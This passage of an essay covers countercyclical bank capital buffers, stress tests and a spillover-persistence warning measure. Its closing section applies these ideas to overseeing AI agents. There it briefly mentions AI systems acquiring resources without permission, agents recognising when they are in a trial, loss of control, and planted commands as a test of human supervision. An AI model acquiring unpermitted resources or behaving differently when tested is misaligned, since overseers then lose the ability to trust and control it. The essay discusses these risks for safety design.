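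Seventeen European countries have adopted a policy of keeping the countercyclical capital buffer above zero in normal times, according to Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge "positive neutral" approach to countercyclical capital buffers*. Britain's normal rate is 2%. Miettinen and Nier advise regulators not to go below the normal rate just because risk indicators have improved. This partly prevents calm from leading to greater exposure. But the buffer is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, so if the average risk weight halves, the same 2% requires half as much capital for each dollar of assets.

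Most countries that had a buffer when the pandemic began released all of it. *Doubling Down* (Jude and Levieuge, 2024) found that for each percentage point released, interest rates on business loans fell by about 0.11 percentage points more than in countries without a release. Miettinen and Nier's review cites studies from Hong Kong, Britain and the European Union in which releases supported lending, especially by banks close to their limits. The Basel Committee (2022), which sets international bank rules, found that lower capital requirements in general had supported lending, but that the evidence was weaker for this buffer.

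The pandemic was also an unusual test because governments supported borrowers so generously that banks lost much less than they might have. Evidence from an ordinary banking crisis is scarcer. Sivec and Volk, whose work Miettinen and Nier cite, studied a Slovenian measure that freed up bank capital in 2008. Afterwards, firms whose banks had an extra percentage point of spare capital received 11% more credit.

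All this evidence concerns the bust. During the boom, the buffer seems to do little to discourage borrowing. In a Swiss study by Basten, raising it by one percentage point increased mortgage rates by only 0.08 percentage points. Regulators welcome this as a sign that the buffer costs little, but it also means that the buffer works mainly by giving banks more capital to absorb losses, not by restraining the boom.

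### Imposing a shock

In a stress test, a regulator invents a severe recession and calculates how much each bank would lose. In the scenario for Britain's 2025 test, the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 14.5% to 11.0%, as TechRound reported. The scenario was harsher than the real turmoil in energy and financial markets in early 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*.

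A value-at-risk estimate falls automatically when markets are calm, but regulators choose how severe a stress test is. The British and Irish central banks have adopted frameworks in which the test gets harsher as a boom develops.

A test can still miss a danger its designers didn't think of, and testing banks one at a time can miss how one bank's sales can force others to sell. The Bank of England is therefore running an exercise on how banks and other investors in private markets would respond to the same global downturn, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE's Financial Policy Committee publishes July 2026 Financial Stability Report* (2026).

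### A warning sign that doesn't follow volatility

Most measures of the danger that one bank's losses pose to others rise and fall with volatility, so regulators who rely on them can miss fragility that builds while markets are calm. *Tackling the Volatility Paradox* (Kubitza, 2024) proposes measuring how long trouble lasts after one institution suffers losses.

Kubitza defines a bad day as one of the worst 5% for an institution's shares, or for the shares of all the other financial institutions in its region. If the two were unrelated, the region would have a bad day 5% of the time, whatever had happened to the institution. The measure starts from the excess over 5% at each delay of τ days:

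excess(τ) = P(region has a bad day τ days later | institution has a bad day) − 5%.

Spillover persistence is the average delay, weighted by this excess. Suppose the excess is 6 points after one day, 3 after two and 1 after three. Persistence is then (6×1 + 3×2 + 1×3)/10, or 1.5 days. If the excesses are 4, 3 and 3, the total is the same but persistence is 1.9 days. Kubitza uses five years of returns at a time and fits a smooth curve to the excesses up to 50 days ahead. If all returns became twice as volatile, the threshold for a bad day would double too, so persistence wouldn't change.

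The data run from 1985 to 2017, and the main sample has 1,067 institutions in 56 countries. Persistence averaged about 18 days. It was 4.5 days longer during banking crises and 4.8 days shorter during stock market booms, though only 1.9 days shorter in booms with more controls. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, it rose slightly for insurers that had to sell assets, compared with other insurers. This fits the idea that losses last longer when institutions are short of money.

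Low persistence was also a warning sign of banking crises. When it was one standard deviation (about 7 days) lower, the chance of a crisis in the following year was 3.3 percentage points higher. The average chance was 19.4%, far above the 3–4% a year in Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer's data, probably because this figure counts every year of a long crisis and gives more weight to countries with many listed institutions. Persistence did not predict future crises when Kubitza calculated it from two older measures that depend on volatility.

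The evidence that low persistence leads to more borrowing is much weaker. The same fall in persistence went with a rise in leverage of only 3% of a standard deviation. The measure was also lowest at the start of stock market booms and rose as the crash approached, so a regulator who expected it to keep falling until the crisis would have relaxed too early. Because Kubitza's regressions use the whole sample, they don't show how many false alarms a regulator would have had in real time.

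### What the rules cost

If the world really has become safer, strict limits waste some of the benefit. A bank that kept its leverage at 10.7 after volatility had permanently halved would be extremely safe, but it could lend twice as much without being riskier than it was before. Estimates in Miettinen and Nier's review suggest that raising capital requirements by one percentage point lowers national output by at most 0.02–0.35%.

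False alarms may be worth tolerating if the response to them costs little. In the earlier example, about 6% of alarms based on low volatility came just before a crisis. If a crisis costs 10% of a year's output, the expected loss after an alarm is 0.6%. A buffer that costs 0.1% is then worthwhile if it reduces the damage by more than a sixth. Making banks stop lending would cost much more, so alarms would have to be right far more often to justify it.

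Risk can also move out of the regulator's reach. Aldasoro, Barth and colleagues (2026), in *Banks and capital requirements*, matched large business loans to the insurance that banks bought against default. When a country raised its buffer by one percentage point, the uninsured share of banks' loans to firms there fell by about 53 points. The banks became safer, but the risk moved to the sellers of the insurance, who may face looser rules. In Croatia, bank-owned leasing companies lent more until regulators extended the rules to them.

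Regulators can also relax after a good run. In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for capital from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%, citing less risk from some large banks and better risk measurement. Some respondents to its request for comments argued that banks' performance in recent shocks showed that requirements could safely fall. Performance under some stress is better evidence than a calm period, but government support had softened the worst of those shocks.

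### What carries over to AI

AI has no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio, but regulators and companies could still watch exposure as well as failures. The warning systems proposed so far mostly track failures. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), for example, proposes a scale from 0, where nobody has seen any warning signs, to 5, where people can no longer control the systems. Level 1 means that signs have appeared only in research, and level 3 means that there have been repeated incidents in real use.

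The proposed warning level usefully counts laboratory evidence before anyone gets hurt. But it would stay the same if a thousand firms gave their agents control of live payments and nothing went wrong. One of the proposal's seven indicators is AI systems acquiring resources without permission, whereas the volatility paradox is mostly about permissions that people grant willingly. If companies matched their safeguards to the warning level, they would loosen them during a quiet period, much as low volatility loosens a value-at-risk limit.

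The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, comes closer to tracking dependence. It requires them to keep a register of their outside technology suppliers and identify those that support critical work. The register would normally include an AI model that a bank rents. Regulators can use the registers to spot a supplier that many banks rely on, but the registers aren't designed to record what each AI system is allowed to do. Insurers could ask for that information before they cover a firm, though this is only a proposal.

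Some developers already have limits that don't loosen just because nothing has gone wrong. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, so a highly capable model needs them even if it has never caused harm. But the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also doesn't limit how much work people delegate to a model.

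A limit on permissions could work in a similar way. Whatever its record at other work, an agent would have to pass trials in a copy of the payment system, with planted faults, before it got access to live payments. About 3,000 trials without a severe failure would rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The firm would learn almost nothing about how safely the agent handles payments from 3,000 letters it had drafted safely. This too is a proposal, and it would work less well if the agent could tell it was in a trial.

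Anthropic's planted commands were a small stress test of human supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' organization, has run two tabletop exercises in which people talked through an imagined loss of control. It found that participants knew little about the possible consequences. Talking can't show whether staff can still do the work themselves, so a firm would learn more by switching off its AI system for a few hours. Netflix has long done something similar with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down some of the company's servers at random to check that the service keeps running.

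Keeping enough staff to take over from an AI system is probably the most expensive remedy. European financial firms must have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports critical work, but the plan can be to switch to another supplier rather than return the work to staff. A stricter rule might limit how much work an AI system does relative to what staff could do without it. The insurer's system handled 1,000 claims a day when its staff could handle 200, a ratio of 5. If the system's workload doubled to 2,000 claims, keeping that ratio would require enough staff to handle 400. After the insurer's staff cuts, those who remained could handle only 100.

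If each person handles 10 claims a day and costs $60,000 a year, the extra 30 people cost $1.8 million a year and can process 300 more claims on each day of an outage. If a day's delay costs the insurer $200 a claim, the extra staff save $60,000 a day, and the insurer would need 30 days of outages a year to break even. Few insurers would pay for this unless the staff did other useful work, such as checking the system's decisions. But the insurer's costs don't include the harm to customers, or to other firms that need the same temporary workers when a shared model fails. As with bank capital, the case for a rule depends on this wider harm, which nobody seems to have measured for AI.

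The buffer's history also suggests how to design such a rule. It would have to let firms use their spare staff during an outage and withdraw a faulty system in stages where that was safe, for the same reason that slower selling helps banks. The rule would also have to count AI used by contractors. Otherwise an insurer could meet its limit by sending claims to an outside company that used the same model and had no spare staff.
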